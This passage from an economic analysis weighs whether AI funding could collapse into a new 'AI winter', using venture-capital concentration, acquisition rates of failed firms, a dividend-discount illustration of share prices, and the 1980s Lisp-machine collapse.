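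The study has several weaknesses as evidence about a future winter. Its data show how much each kind of company received, but not whether the same investors moved their money from one kind to another. In 2025 sovereign wealth funds, cloud companies and chipmakers began to invest tens of billions of dollars at a time, so much of the recent growth came from new funders. If these new funders left, the older ones might be too small to replace them. A list of prominent companies also tends to leave out small firms that failed unnoticed.

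The claim that total funding never halved depends on which total one uses. The AI Index's wider series roughly halved after inflation between 2021 and 2023. For the 1980s, the study relies on conference attendance and the failure of Lisp-machine companies because nobody has a good series for the whole field's funding.

AI funding is much more concentrated than it was in 2021. That year AI received 35% of American venture capital, and investors spread it across office software, vehicles, healthcare and chips. In 2026 it received 83%, and the leading model developers took most of the money in the study's database. If their funding halved, they would lose $147 billion a year. Self-driving, chip and drug-discovery companies together raised $43 billion, and to make up the loss they would have to raise more than four times that. Investors might move money from large models to other uses of AI,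 but probably not quickly enough to prevent a downturn.

Of the AI companies in the study that closed, sold themselves or otherwise stopped being independent, larger firms absorbed between 60% and 83%, depending on the period. Such purchases can keep research teams working without government help, even after investors have lost money. But they depend on buyers with cash, and in a general slump the usual buyers would be cutting their own spending.

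### The limits of a few months of prices

A share price depends on both the profits investors expect and the return they want, and the price alone does not show which has changed. In the simplest formula, a share that will pay D next year is worth D/(r − g), where r is the yearly return investors want and g is the rate at which they expect payments to grow. A share that will pay $3 next year is worth $100 if r is 8% and g is 5%. Its value falls to $75 if interest rates rise and investors want 9%, or if r stays at 8% but they expect growth of only 4%. Only the second fall reflects less confidence in the business, and even that could come from fear of price competition rather than doubts about the technology.

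A fall from a record high can also exaggerate the change in how much money companies have available to spend. After losing 9.3% on 5 November, Nvidia's shares were only 2.6% lower than at the start of the year. Traders who bought in early October had lost heavily, but a company that made its plans in January had little reason to change them because of the share price. On 4 December the Nasdaq was almost exactly where it had been on 5 November, despite the turmoil in between.

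Spending usually changes more slowly than prices. In the last AI winter, the market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, and DARPA reduced its budget for AI and robotics over the following two years. Today's companies also have leases, orders and half-finished buildings that would keep them spending for some time after they decided to cut back. If funding began to fall in early 2027, it would have to stay at or below half its previous level until at least 2029 to meet the strict test for a winter.
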